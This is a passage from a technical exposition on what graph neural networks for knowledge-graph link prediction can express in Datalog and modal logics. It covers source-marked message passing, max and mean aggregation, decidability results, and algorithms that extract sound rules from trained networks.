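To find all facts of the form R(a, v) for a given a, we can reserve one position in the initial vectors and set it to 1 for a and 0 for every other vertex. We then run the network and read the answer for each v from v's vertex alone. This turns a question about the pair (a, v) into one about v in a graph where a is marked. For another source, we move the mark and run the same network again. *A Theory of Link Prediction via Relational Weisfeiler-Leman on Knowledge Graphs* calls this conditional message passing. NBFNet (2021) and RED-GNN (2022) both use it.

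These networks usually aggregate over incoming edges, so information travels from the source in the direction of the edges. As an example, take two copies of a path, which defeated the four-colour pair encoding:

R(a, b), R(b, c), R(a′, b′), R(b′, c′)

The network has one number per vertex. Each of its two layers replaces this number with the largest number among the vertices that have an R edge to the vertex. With a as the source, we get:

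| Vertex | Start | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| a′, b′, c′ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With threshold 1, the network derives R(a, c) but not R(a, c′), as transitivity requires. One layer is enough for the copying rule because the mark moves only from a to b.

We can translate such networks into Datalog by combining all the runs into one graph. *A Theory of Link Prediction via Relational Weisfeiler-Leman on Knowledge Graphs* uses this construction in its proofs. The result is essentially the all-pairs encoding that made transitivity possible, with g(x, v) standing for v in the run with source x. Edges now change the second constant of a pair, and only the vertices g(x, x) carry the mark. In the notation used for canonical encodings, where vertices receive vectors along outgoing edges, a fact R(w, v) gives an edge E_R from g(x,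 v) to g(x, w). The two-layer network is equivalent, apart from copying rules, to

E_R(p, q) ∧ E_R(q, s) ∧ Source(s) → U_R(p)

Only a vertex of the form g(x, x) can match s. Replacing p with g(x, z) and q with g(x, y) gives R(x, y) ∧ R(y, z) → R(x, z).

The earlier theorem for monotonic max GNNs applies to this graph, so a source-marked network of this kind also has an equivalent Datalog program. The body of a rule for S(x, y) is a tree whose edges lead towards y, except that x may occur in it any number of times, so the body may contain cycles through x. A three-layer network can therefore tell whether the source lies on a triangle, because the mark returns to the source after three layers on a triangle but after six on a hexagon.

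### The logic of marked networks

For networks with arbitrary weights, the paper describes the computable properties φ(x, y) with a logic. Its basic formulas are the initial labels of pairs, which at least show whether x = y. If φ and ψ are formulas of the logic, so are

- ¬φ(x, y)
- φ(x, y) ∧ ψ(x, y)
- ∃^{≥N} z (φ(x, z) ∧ R(z, y)), which means that at least N constants z satisfy φ(x, z) and have an R edge to y.

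In this logic, the variable x stays fixed throughout, just as the source stays fixed during a run. By the theorem, conditional networks without a global readout compute a property definable in first-order logic exactly when this logic can express it. Transitivity takes two steps. Starting from x = y, the third construction gives R(x, y), and applying it again gives ∃z (R(x, z) ∧ R(z, y)).

The paper also uses a version of colour refinement to describe which pairs the networks can distinguish. In this version, the new colour of (u, v) depends on its old colour and on the colours of the pairs (u, w) for all facts R(w, v). Qiu and colleagues reach a matching result for NBFNet, RED-GNN and similar systems. They treat the source as a named constant and show that the networks can learn exactly the rules that graded modal logic can express with this constant.

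Without reversed edges, a marked network cannot compute even the rule HasCapital(y, x) → CapitalOf(x, y), because the mark would have to travel against the direction of the edge. *A Theory of Link Prediction via Relational Weisfeiler-Leman on Knowledge Graphs* proves that reversed edges strictly increase what these networks can distinguish. A global readout also lets the networks express properties that involve non-neighbours, such as ∃^{≥N} z (φ(x, z) ∧ ¬R(z, y)).

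Unless the network has a readout, marking also fails when no path connects the source to the target. The rule

Likes(x, w) ∧ Novel(y) → Recommend(x, y)

recommends every novel to anyone who likes something. If bob and idiot are in separate parts of the graph, nothing about Bob's likes reaches the vertex for idiot. The paper gives a counterexample of this kind, in which two possible sources have different neighbours but the target is isolated. A scoring function has no such difficulty, since it uses the vectors of both constants.

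| Rule | Pair vertices, four colours | Scoring function | Marked source |
|---|---|---|---|
| R(x, y) → S(x, y) | yes | no | yes |
| Likes(x, w) ∧ Novel(y) → Recommend(x, y) | no | yes | no |
| R(x, y) ∧ R(y, z) → R(x, z) | no | no | yes |

The last column assumes that the network has no readout.

### Two paths through the same constant

A marked network can check that several paths start at the source, but not that they meet at some other constant on the way. Qiu and colleagues call the simplest such structure U:

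R₁(x, z) ∧ R₂(z, u) ∧ R₃(u, y) ∧ R₄(z, v) ∧ R₅(v, y) → S(x, y)

Both paths from x to y go through z. If we allow a different constant z′ on the path through v, we get a structure called T:

R₁(x, z) ∧ R₂(z, u) ∧ R₃(u, y) ∧ R₁(x, z′) ∧ R₄(z′, v) ∧ R₅(v, y) → S(x, y)

The T rule fits the tree shape, because only x occurs in both branches. The U rule does not. To see that no marked network computes it, take the dataset

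- R₁(a, b), R₂(b, c), R₃(c, e), R₄(b, d), R₅(d, e)
- R₁(a, b′), R₂(b′, c′), R₃(c′, e′), R₄(b′, d′), R₅(d′, e′)

and cross two of its edges by replacing R₅(d, e) and R₅(d′, e′) with R₅(d, e′) and R₅(d′, e). The U rule derives S(a, e) before the change but not after it. With a marked, each vertex without a prime has the same vector as its primed counterpart, so crossing the edges changes no vector in any layer. This remains true with reversed edges and negative weights.

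In the synthetic tests by Qiu and colleagues, RED-GNN and NBFNet predicted every test fact correctly for chains, chains with side branches, and T. For U, RED-GNN's accuracy was 40.5% and NBFNet's was 54.1%. To improve this, the paper gives a unique initial vector to every vertex with more than d outgoing edges, where d is a tuned setting. The shared constant z then has its own label, which the network can detect on both paths. This raised the accuracy to 79.7% and 83.8%, but the learned rules now contain particular constants.

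*Enhancing Logical Expressiveness in Graph Neural Networks via Path-Neighbor Aggregation* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes PN-GNN, a method that doesn't use such labels. It first runs a marked network. For each target, it then collects the final vectors of the vertices on paths from the source, groups them by their distances from the source and the target, and combines them with the target's own vector. The implementation uses the (source, target) distance pairs (1, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 1).

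In the example, b is the only vertex one step from a and two steps from e. After we cross the edges, two vertices are in this position, b and b′. The paper's proof uses this difference. The network computes s − n + 1 and limits the result to the range from 0 to 1, where s is 1 if the T body matches and 0 otherwise, and n is the number of vertices in this position. The output is 1 for the original dataset and 0 for the crossed one.

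This separates the two structures but is not equivalent to the U rule. If we add another path R₁(a, g), R₂(g, k), R₃(k, e) to the original dataset, the U rule still derives S(a, e), but n rises to 2 and the network's output drops to 0.

In experiments by Yu and colleagues, PN-GNN ranked the right answer first for 69.9% of the U queries, compared with 54.1% for NBFNet. The gain comes from the groups at distances 1 and 2, since a version with only the vertices one step from both ends scored 48.7%. Unique labels did even better on this dataset, beating NBFNet by 21.6 percentage points. But when the constants in the test rules had no labels in training, unique labels scored only 59.5%, compared with 56.8% for NBFNet and 68.9% for PN-GNN. That test set has 74 facts, so PN-GNN's lead over NBFNet is nine correct answers.

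On standard benchmarks, the improvements are small. PN-GNN ranked the right answer first for 33.1% of queries on FB15k-237, a dataset of general knowledge, compared with 32.1% for NBFNet. On WN18RR, a dataset of word relations, the figures were 49.9% and 49.7%. On eight benchmark versions whose test constants do not occur in training, PN-GNN ranked the right answer in the top ten 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points more often.

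### One run per source

A marked network needs a separate run for each source, but each run covers all targets. With m binary facts, each layer passes m messages per run, so covering all n sources takes n · m messages per layer, which equals the number of edges in the all-pairs encoding. Marking does save memory, because the system can process one source at a time. In the general form of conditional message passing, the computation also depends on the query's predicate, so completing a whole knowledge graph takes a run for every combination of source and predicate.

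A scoring function needs only one run of the network for all sources and predicates, and then computes n² scores for each predicate. PN-GNN adds computation to marking. On four versions of FB15k-237, it took about 1.5 to 2 times as long as NBFNet and used about 1% more memory.

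## What changes when weights may be negative or neighbours are averaged?

The equivalence theorems for monotonic GNNs, including those that sum over neighbours, require nonnegative weights. Ordinary training also produces negative weights, and many GNNs average over a vertex's neighbours. Either can make a network lose a conclusion when facts are added to the dataset. A Datalog program never loses a conclusion this way, so describing these networks requires a different logic.

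### A network that compares two counts

In a dataset of book reviews, for example, a fact Review(x, y) links a book x to a review y, which may be Good, Bad or neither. A one-layer network with no bias sums over each book's reviews, with weight 1 for Good, −1 for Bad and 0 for everything else. It then applies ReLU and derives Approved(x) if the result is at least 1. The sum for a book with g good and b bad reviews is g − b, so the network approves exactly the books with more good reviews than bad ones.

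From Review(emma, r₁) and Good(r₁), the network derives Approved(emma). If we add Review(emma, r₂) and Bad(r₂), the score drops to 0 and the network no longer derives Approved(emma). A Datalog program that derives Approved(emma) from the first two facts would still derive it from all four. The network therefore has no equivalent Datalog program, even if we allow inequalities and any number of rounds.

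First-order logic has negation and the quantifiers "there exists" and "for all", so it can express that a book has a good review and no bad one. But it cannot compare two counts that have no upper bound. A formula with at most q nested quantifiers gives the same answer for a book with q + 1 good and q bad reviews as for a book with q of each, whereas the network approves only the first. The formula fails because each nested quantifier lets it refer to one more constant, and q constants are too few to distinguish q + 1 good reviews from q. *The Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (Grohe, 2021) gives the similar example that a GNN can test whether a vertex has twice as many neighbours with one label as with another.

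If we keep the weights and change only the aggregation, the scores before ReLU are:

| Reviews of the book | Sum | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 good | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 good, 1 bad | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 good, 1 bad, 4 neutral | 2 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 good, 3 bad | −2 | 0 | −0.5 |

With the maximum, a book's score is 1 exactly when it has a good review and no bad one, a condition that first-order logic can express. Even neutral reviews change the score when the mean is used instead.

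### Max aggregation with negative weights

*Bridging Max Graph Neural Networks and Datalog with Negation* (Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau, KR 2024) studies networks that aggregate by maximum in every layer. The weights may be any real numbers, and the activation function and the final yes-or-no function are arbitrary. The paper proves that, under the canonical encoding, each such network computes the same function as a program in Datalog with negation, applied for a fixed number of rounds.

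The negation here is negation as failure. A condition "not Q" in a rule body holds if the fact Q is missing from the current dataset, so the program treats missing facts as false. For the review network with max aggregation, five rules are enough:

Review(x, y) → Link(x, y)

Review(x, y) ∧ Good(y) → HasGood(x)

Review(x, y) ∧ Bad(y) → HasBad(x)

HasGood(x) ∧ not HasBad(x) → Approved(x)

Link(x, y) → Review(x, y)

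Link, HasGood and HasBad are auxiliary predicates, which never occur in the input. We apply the program twice, using only the results of the first round as input to the second. Suppose *Emma* has one good review, and *The Idiot* has one good and one bad review. The first round derives HasGood(emma), HasGood(idiot), HasBad(idiot) and a Link fact for each review. The second round derives Approved(emma) and restores the Review facts. It doesn't derive HasGood and HasBad again, because the first round stored the Review facts as Link facts.

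One round would not be enough. Suppose a rule derives Approved(emma) when *Emma* has a single good review r₁. If we add a bad review r₂, the facts about emma and r₁ stay the same, so the same match still derives Approved(emma). A negated atom can exclude only facts about constants in the match, and r₂ is not one of them. The auxiliary predicate HasBad turns the condition on all reviews into a fact about the book.

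#### Why the maximum keeps the values finite

The general construction depends on a max network producing only finitely many different numbers across all datasets. Input entries are 0 or 1. If only finitely many values can occur at each position of one layer, the maximum over any number of neighbours is one of these values, or 0 if there are no neighbours. The next layer therefore has only finitely many possible inputs and outputs. With a sum, a vertex with n neighbours labelled Good may receive the number n, so infinitely many values are possible.

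The program uses one auxiliary predicate for each layer, position and possible value. For the review network, we can write Good₁(y) if the vertex for y has a 1 in its Good position, Bad₀(y) if it has a 0 in its Bad position, and SomeBad₁(x) if some neighbour of x has a 1 in its Bad position. Leaving out conditions that don't affect the score, a typical rule for a layer is

Link(x, y) ∧ Good₁(y) ∧ Link(x, z) ∧ Bad₀(z) ∧ not SomeBad₁(x) → Approved₁(x)

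Together, the atoms with z and the negated atom mean that the largest Bad entry among the neighbours is 0. In general, a rule requires some neighbour to have a particular value and no neighbour to have a larger one. Variants of the rule cover vertices without neighbours. The variables of each rule form a tree with x at the root, as in the monotonic case.

A network with L layers needs L + 2 rounds: one to turn the input facts into 0/1 values, one for each layer, and one to turn the final values back into facts. The review network would take three rounds, one more than our shorter program.

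The full program is much larger than ours. In the review network, a vertex's own vector and the aggregate of its neighbours' vectors each have eight possible values, which gives 64 rules of this shape for each output position. A second layer of the same size could receive up to 65 different values per position, and would then need up to 65⁶ (about 75 billion) rules for each output position. Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau tried to list the full programs of trained networks but found this difficult because there were so many rules.

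#### When the negation disappears

If the network satisfies the earlier conditions for monotonic max GNNs, we can delete all negated atoms from the program without changing its final output. A rule may then match a neighbour that does not have the largest value, so the program may derive several values for the same position. But with nonnegative weights and an increasing activation function, none of them exceeds the true value, so if one reaches the threshold, the true value does too. Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau then combine the rules of successive rounds into an ordinary Datalog program that needs only one round. In the review program, by contrast, deleting "not HasBad(x)" would make it approve *The Idiot*.

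Their theorem translates networks into programs but not the reverse. For graphs with a single edge colour, *Logical Characterizations of GNNs with Mean Aggregation* (Schönherr and Lutz, 2025) proves both directions, using modal logic instead of Datalog. It shows that max networks compute exactly the properties that modal formulas can express, and that ReLU is sufficient for this. The formula for the review network is ◇Good ∧ ¬◇Bad.

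A tree-like rule body without inequalities is a modal formula built from labels, ∧ and ◇, and several rules with the same head act like ∨. Monotonic max GNNs therefore compute the modal formulas without negation. Together with the result above, this shows that allowing negative weights adds negation, which also makes □ available.

### How averaging dilutes evidence

Schönherr and Lutz note that software such as PyTorch Geometric often uses the mean as its default aggregation. With the mean, a network can lose conclusions when facts are added to its input, even if all its weights are nonnegative. Morris and Horrocks (2025) study this case in *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks*. Their networks have nonnegative weights and continuous, increasing and nonnegative activation functions, and derive a fact if its score is at least a threshold t.

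One of their examples has a single layer, a weight of 1 for one label, no bias and a threshold of 0.5. If the label is Good, the network approves a book when at least half of its reviews are good. A book with one good and one neutral review scores 0.5 and passes. A second neutral review lowers the score to 1/3, so the network rejects the book. No first-order formula is equivalent to this network either, by the same counting argument as for the comparison of good and bad reviews.

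#### Which monotonic rules can be sound?

A network without an equivalent program may still have sound rules. Morris and Horrocks consider a broad class of monotonic rules. The bodies combine unary facts about x with conditions that x has at least n neighbours of some kind. These neighbours may have to meet further conditions of the same type, and the bodies may use "and" and "or". If such a rule is sound for a mean network with nonnegative weights, then a finite set of sound rules of the following form derives everything that it derives:

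A₁(x) ∧ … ∧ A_k(x) ∧ P₁(x, y₁) ∧ … ∧ P_j(x, y_j) → A(x)

The body may require x to have neighbours, but it cannot require anything of them.

To see why, suppose the rule Review(x, y) ∧ Good(y) → Approved(x) is sound. Take a book with one good review and m neutral ones. The rule applies for every m, so the book's score is always at least t. As m grows, the average over its reviews approaches the average for a book with only neutral reviews. Because the network is continuous, the score also approaches the score of a book with only neutral reviews, which is therefore at least t. The network approves such books, so the rule Review(x, y) → Approved(x) is sound too. But this simpler rule is unsound for the network that requires half of the reviews to be good, so the original rule is also unsound for that network.

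We can test any rule of the simpler form on one dataset, which contains A₁(a), …, A_k(a) and P₁(a, b), …, P_j(a, b), where b is a fresh constant with no other facts. The rule is sound exactly when the network derives A(a) from this dataset. One dataset is enough because, in any other dataset where the body matches, the neighbours' vectors are at least as large as the vector of b, so their average is too. If the body is empty, the test dataset contains only P(b, a).

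With δ unary and k binary predicates, there are δ · 2^(δ+k) rules to test. Morris and Horrocks print the exponent as a product, but the sum matches their count of 360,448 rules for WN18RR, where δ = 11 and k = 4. That is few enough to test them all, but testing every rule quickly becomes impractical for larger vocabularies.

For link prediction, Morris and Horrocks use the pair encoding with four colours. In an encoded dataset, the vertex (x, y) has exactly one c₃ neighbour, (y, x), and the mean of one vector is that vector. A single layer can therefore compute Sibling(y, x) → Sibling(x, y), just as it can with the maximum. Morris and Horrocks overstate their result when they conclude that every monotonic rule that is sound for the whole system follows from rules such as R₁(x, y) ∧ R₂(x, y) → R₃(x, y), which use only facts about the same ordered pair. Their theorem covers all graphs, including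 ones the encoder never produces. The test on one dataset does not find the Sibling rule.

#### Explanations with an upper limit

To explain individual predictions, the paper uses a class of first-order rules that can limit the number of neighbours. For example, the following rule is sound for the network that requires half of the reviews to be good:

Review(x, y) ∧ Review(x, z) ∧ y ≠ z ∧ Good(y) ∧ "x has at most two reviews" → Approved(x)

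The limit prevents further reviews from diluting the good one. If a third review appears, the rule no longer applies. Every possible number of reviews needs its own rule, so no finite set of such rules is equivalent to the network.

In general, suppose an L-layer network derives a fact A(a). The rule that explains this fact lists the unary facts about a and all of a's neighbours for each binary predicate, with the condition that there are no other neighbours. It then describes each neighbour in the same way, up to L steps from a. If a constant has no neighbours for some predicate, the rule does not need to exclude them, since a first neighbour cannot lower an aggregate of 0. Morris and Horrocks prove that the rule is sound and derives A(a). The rule may be long, because it describes everything within L steps of a along outgoing edges, whether or not it affects the prediction.

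### What averaging networks can express

Schönherr and Lutz also allow negative weights with mean aggregation and compare two settings. In the first, we may choose a different network for each graph size. Mean networks then express exactly the properties definable in ratio modal logic, whose formulas can require that at least, or more than, a given fraction of a vertex's neighbours satisfy another formula. In this setting, mean networks express more than max networks but less than sum networks, which correspond to graded modal logic.

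The Datalog theorems apply to the other setting, where one network must work for graphs of every size. For this setting, the paper considers properties definable in monadic second-order logic and assumes that the network computes continuous functions and applies a threshold at the end. Under these conditions, mean networks express exactly the properties of alternation-free modal logic, in which a formula may use ◇ or □ repeatedly but may not mix them, except to test whether a vertex has any neighbours. Among properties definable in monadic second-order logic, mean networks are therefore weaker than max networks.

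For example, a single max layer can accept exactly the books that have a good review and no bad one, but no continuous mean network with a threshold can. Suppose such a network accepts scores of at least t. It must accept a book with one good review and any number of neutral ones. By the dilution argument, it then also accepts a book with only neutral reviews, which is wrong because that book has no good review. Now suppose the network accepts only scores above t. A book with one bad review and m good ones must score at most t for every m. As m grows, this score approaches that of a book with only good reviews, which therefore also scores at most t and is wrongly rejected.

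The two kinds of threshold correspond to the two kinds of formula. If the score must be above t, the network can express formulas with ◇, since an average of nonnegative numbers is above 0 if any of them is. If the score only needs to be at least t, the formulas use □, and ◇ occurs only in the condition that x has a neighbour. This agrees with the rules that Morris and Horrocks found, whose bodies can require neighbours to exist but not to have particular properties.

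Both assumptions are necessary. If the activation function can be discontinuous, mean networks can express all of ratio modal logic. If the final yes-or-no function can be any function, mean networks with continuous activation functions can express all of modal logic. The proof of the second result represents true with irrational numbers and false with rational ones, which no practical network could do.

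The comparison with max networks no longer holds for properties that monadic second-order logic cannot express. A mean network can test whether a book has more good reviews than bad ones by checking whether the difference between the two averages is above 0. No max network can do this, and ratio modal logic cannot express it either. Ratio modal logic can express that more than half of a vertex's neighbours have label P on more than half of their own neighbours, but no continuous mean network with a threshold can test this.

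### First-order properties and global readouts

Much of the work on logic and GNNs starts from a theorem in *The Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks* (Barceló, Kostylev and colleagues, 2020). It states that a GNN without a global readout can compute a vertex property expressible in first-order logic if and only if graded modal logic can also express that property. In graded modal logic, the formula ◇^{≥N}φ holds at a vertex when at least N of its neighbours satisfy φ. No choice of weights or aggregation function gets around this limit, and GNNs that sum over neighbours and use a ReLU capped at 1 can compute every property that graded modal logic can express.

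This theorem covers only properties that first-order logic can express, so it does not apply to the network that compares good and bad reviews. The Datalog theorems do not require the property to be expressible in first-order logic, but they cover only restricted classes of networks. The two kinds of result agree where both apply. For example, the novelist network computes Novelist ∨ ◇^{≥2}Novel, where ◇ refers to Author edges, and the rule with the inequality y ≠ z expresses ◇^{≥2}Novel.

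Barceló and colleagues also study networks with a global readout and compare them with C², the two-variable logic with counting. Its formulas use only the variables x and y, which can be reused, and quantifiers of the form "there are at least N". Every C² formula has an equivalent network with readouts, even if the formula relates unconnected vertices, as the earlier rule Novel(x) ∧ Strike(y) → Delayed(x) does. To check whether a vertex has a non-neighbour with some property, a network can subtract the number of neighbours with that property from the total number of vertices with it, which requires a negative weight.

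One experiment trained networks to detect whether a vertex is red and its graph contains a blue vertex. On line-shaped graphs, a one-layer network with a readout classified every test vertex correctly. A seven-layer network without a readout reached 89.2% accuracy on graphs of the same size as those in training. About 20% of the vertices had the property, so labelling every vertex negative would have given about 80% accuracy.

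Barceló and colleagues left open whether readout networks can compute any first-order property outside C². *Aggregate-Combine-Readout GNNs Are More Expressive Than Logic C2* (Hauke and Wałęga, 2025) proved that these networks can. Its example for directed graphs is the property that the edges form a strict linear order, with every vertex pointing to all later ones. First-order logic can express this property with three variables, which it needs to state transitivity, but C² cannot express it.

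The network tests whether a graph is a strict linear order without checking transitivity directly. Its first layer gives a vertex with n incoming edges the number 10ⁿ, and the second adds up the numbers of the vertices with edges into it. In an order of four vertices, the first-layer numbers are 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and the sums are 0, 1, 11 and 111. The readout checks that all the first-layer numbers differ and that each vertex with the number 10ⁿ has a sum written as n ones. These conditions hold only for strict linear orders.

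This network uses specially designed aggregation functions, but *Towards Understanding the Expressive Power of GNNs with Global Readout* (Funk and Kojelis, 2026) shows that networks with ordinary sums can also compute properties that C² cannot express. If we limit either the aggregation over neighbours or the number of neighbours in the input, the first-order properties that readout networks compute are exactly those that graded modal logic with global counting can express. Like the theorem of Barceló and colleagues, this result covers only the first-order properties that the networks compute.

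### Logics that cover whole classes of networks

One way to cover all networks of a class is to limit how far they can count. Cuenca Grau, Feng and Wałęga (2025), in *The Correspondence Between Bounded Graph Neural Networks and Fragments of First-Order Logic*, match several such classes with logics:

| What each layer aggregates over | If it ignores repeated vectors | If it counts them up to a bound |
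|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | Modal logic | Graded modal logic |
| Neighbours and the whole graph | Modal logic with "some vertex satisfies φ" | Graded modal logic with "at least N vertices satisfy φ" |
| Neighbours and non-neighbours | First-order logic with two variables | C² |

These networks compute only first-order properties, so the results need no additional restriction. Their aggregation function itself sets the bound, whereas in a monotonic network with sums the bound follows from the weights, because beyond a certain number of neighbours, further ones cannot change the output.

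To describe networks that compare unlimited counts, we need a logic with arithmetic. Benedikt, Lu and Tan (2024), in *Decidability of Graph Neural Networks via Logical Characterizations*, use Presburger quantifiers, which multiply counts by fixed integers, add them and compare the result with a number. The condition for approving a book becomes

#y[Review(x, y) ∧ Good(y)] − #y[Review(x, y) ∧ Bad(y)] ≥ 1

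where #y counts the constants y for which the formula in brackets holds. Formulas can also be nested inside such counts.

The paper proves that every GNN with sums, rational weights and eventually constant activation functions has an equivalent formula of this kind. An eventually constant function stays the same below some number and above another, as ReLU does when capped at 1. The result includes networks with readouts and networks that compute properties first-order logic cannot express.

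The proof again relies on each layer having only finitely many possible values. If the weights and biases have a common denominator p and the previous layer's values have a common denominator q, a sum of any length is a multiple of 1/(pq). Only finitely many such multiples lie between the two numbers where the activation function becomes constant. The proof then uses one formula for each possible value, much as the Datalog program for max networks uses one predicate for each. The argument fails with an irrational weight because, for example, √2 times one count minus another can take infinitely many values between 0 and 1.

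The Datalog theorem for monotonic networks with sums covers different networks from those Benedikt and colleagues study, because it requires activation functions that grow without bound, such as ordinary ReLU. It relies on nonnegative weights to make large values irrelevant, whereas Benedikt and colleagues rely on the cap on their activation functions.

Martin Grohe describes GNNs with ordinary ReLU and arbitrary weights using a guarded first-order logic with counting terms. Its formulas can add and multiply counts, and "guarded" means that they can only count neighbours of vertices they have already mentioned. According to Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau, this logic can describe GNNs under mild restrictions, including those that first-order logic can't describe. The logic can express more than a single GNN can compute on graphs of all sizes. According to Schönherr and Lutz, Grohe obtains an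 exact match only with a different network for each graph size and additional built-in relations. Formulas of this logic also don't let a reader trace a conclusion to a short list of matching facts, as a Datalog program does.

### Questions that no algorithm can answer

A basic question about a network is whether it ever derives a particular fact, such as Approved(x), on any dataset. For a Datalog program without negation, this is easy, because it only needs a rule with that head whose inequalities can be satisfied. For GNNs with sums and rational weights, the answers of Benedikt and colleagues depend on the activation function and on where vertices receive vectors from:

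| Each vertex aggregates over | ReLU capped at 1 | Ordinary ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Out-neighbours | Decidable | Decidable |
| In- and out-neighbours | Decidable | Undecidable |
| Out-neighbours and the whole graph | Open | Undecidable |
| In- and out-neighbours and the whole graph | Undecidable | Undecidable |

"Undecidable" means that no algorithm gives the correct answer for every network in the class. Benedikt and colleagues conclude that no decidable logic can capture such a class. Adding reversed edges, which earlier helped a network recommend books, is therefore enough to make the question undecidable for networks with ordinary ReLU.

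Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange proved in 2023 that some verification problems for GNNs are undecidable. According to Benedikt and colleagues, one such problem is whether certain vertices can receive a particular output value, for networks that always distinguish a vertex from its neighbours. Sälzer and Lange also found a decidable case, which uses a different kind of specification and limits how many neighbours a vertex can have in the input graphs.

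For the undecidable ReLU classes, no algorithm can test every Datalog rule for soundness either. Given any network in such a class, we can build a second one that derives Approved exactly where the first does not. This takes one more layer with a negative weight, because with rational weights the scores below the threshold cannot come arbitrarily close to it. The rule ⊤ → Approved(x) is sound for the second network exactly when the first never derives Approved. An algorithm that could test even this rule for every network would therefore decide whether a given network ever derives Approved, which is undecidable. For a monotonic max GNN, a single run is enough to test this rule, because it is sound exactly when the network derives Approved(a) from the dataset P(b, a), where a has no unary facts and no outgoing edges.

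## How are rules extracted from a trained network?

Rule extraction requires testing rules for soundness, which is always possible for monotonic networks. In the 2026 article, Tena Cucala and colleagues give algorithms that check a single rule, explain a single prediction and extract a complete program. With max aggregation, checking a rule or explaining a prediction takes seconds, but extracting a complete program often fails to finish within hours.

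### Checking one rule

A single run of a monotonic max GNN, with a separate constant for each variable in a rule, shows whether the rule is sound, because merging constants never lowers a maximum. The computation required grows linearly with the size of the rule.

With sums, merging can lower a score. The novelist network from earlier, for example, needs two novels to reach its threshold of 1. We can test this rule on it:

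Author(x, y) ∧ Author(x, z) ∧ Novel(y) ∧ Novel(z) → Novelist(x)

| Merged variables | Dataset | Score of x | Head derived? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | Author(a, b), Author(a, c), Novel(b), Novel(c) | 2 − 1 = 1 | yes |
| x and y | Author(a, a), Author(a, c), Novel(a), Novel(c) | 2 − 1 = 1 | yes |
| x and z | Author(a, b), Author(a, a), Novel(b), Novel(a) | 2 − 1 = 1 | yes |
| y and z | Author(a, b), Novel(b) | 1 − 1 = 0 | no |
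| all three | Author(a, a), Novel(a) | 1 − 1 = 0 | no |

The rule passes the test with separate constants but is unsound. If we add y ≠ z to the body, the last two datasets no longer satisfy it and the rule becomes sound. A merge can lower a sum only if it turns two neighbours of the same vertex into one, but the general test runs the network on every merge that the inequalities allow, which means 115,975 merges for a body with ten variables and no inequalities.

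For a max network, adding inequalities to a rule doesn't change whether it is sound. The test that uses a separate constant for each variable satisfies every inequality, and if the network passes that test, the rule is also sound without the inequalities.

We can apply the test to rules from any source. In the 2022 paper, Tena Cucala and colleagues tested rules from AnyBURL, which samples paths in a knowledge graph and turns frequent patterns into rules without training a network. Across twelve benchmarks, AnyBURL produced 2,499 tree-like rules, and 934 of them were sound for the max networks trained on the same data. They also counted the AnyBURL rules for which the network derived all the same facts on the test data, though it may have derived others too. On the first benchmark, 1,371 of 2,812 rules met this weaker condition. Only 252 of the 2,812 were tree-like, and 72 of these were sound.

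### Explaining one prediction

Suppose a network derives U(a) from a dataset, and we want a sound rule that derives the same fact. We can use the whole dataset as the rule's body, replacing each constant with a variable. If the network aggregates by sum, the body also needs an inequality between every two variables, though the article omits these inequalities. This rule is sound, but its body is as long as the dataset, so it explains little and rarely applies to other data.

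Algorithm 1 in the article finds a smaller, tree-like body by tracing the computation backwards from a, as in the earlier proof for max networks. It also handles sums. It records which vector positions are relevant for each variable in each layer, so that it can use zero weights to leave out facts that cannot affect the score.

The article demonstrates the algorithm on the two-layer network that lost its U₁ facts in an earlier example. The network sums over neighbours and has the threshold 0.5. Its only nonzero parameters are in these matrices, with semicolons between rows:

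- A₁ = (0.1 0; 0 0)
- B₁ = (1 0; 1 0)
- A₂ = (0 0; 0.5 0.5)

The input is U₁(a), U₁(b), E(a, b), E(b, d), E(a, e), which gives these vectors:

| Vertex | Input | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | (1.1, 1) | (0, 1.05) |
| b | (1, 0) | (0.1, 0) | (0, 0.05) |
| d | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| e | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

To explain U₂(a), the algorithm works as follows:

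1. It introduces the variable x for a. The relevant number after layer 2 is the second one, 1.05, because this is the score for U₂.
2. In layer 2, the second row of A₂ has 0.5 in both columns. Both of a's numbers after layer 1, 1.1 and 1, are therefore relevant. The matrix B₂ is zero, so the algorithm adds no neighbours.
3. In layer 1, the first column of A₁ contains 0.1, so a's input entry for U₁ is relevant. The second column is zero, so its entry for U₂ is not.
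4. The first column of B₁ is nonzero, so the neighbours' entries for U₁ are relevant too. The neighbours of a are b and e, but e has a 0 in this position. The algorithm adds only the atom E(x, y), where y stands for b.
5. It then adds the unary input facts at all relevant positions, which are U₁(x) and U₁(y).

The result is the rule

U₁(x) ∧ E(x, y) ∧ U₁(y) → U₂(x)

If several neighbours contribute to a sum, the algorithm adds them to the rule in order of decreasing value until their total equals the aggregate. It also adds an inequality between every two of them, so that a match of the rule cannot count one neighbour twice. For an ordinary sum, this includes every neighbour with a nonzero value, although the network's weights limit how many are needed. For a maximum, one neighbour is enough.

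The rule's length depends heavily on how many weights are zero. If none are, the number of atoms can grow exponentially with the number of layers. Trained monotonic networks often have many zero weights because training can replace every negative weight with 0. In the article's experiments, the algorithm produced rule bodies of at most a few dozen atoms.

### Shortening the explanation

As we saw when this network first came up, the condition U₁(x) is unnecessary. The soundness test confirms this for the shorter rule E(x, y) ∧ U₁(y) → U₂(x). The network uses sums, so we need two datasets:

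- With separate constants, the dataset is E(a, b), U₁(b). After layer 1, the vertex for a has the vector (1, 1), so its final score is 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 1 = 1.
- With x and y merged, the dataset is E(a, a), U₁(a). The vector after layer 1 is (1.1, 1), and the final score is 0.5 · 1.1 + 0.5 · 1 = 1.05.

Both scores are above 0.5, so the shorter rule is sound. We cannot shorten it further, because removing either remaining atom reduces the score of x in the test to 0.

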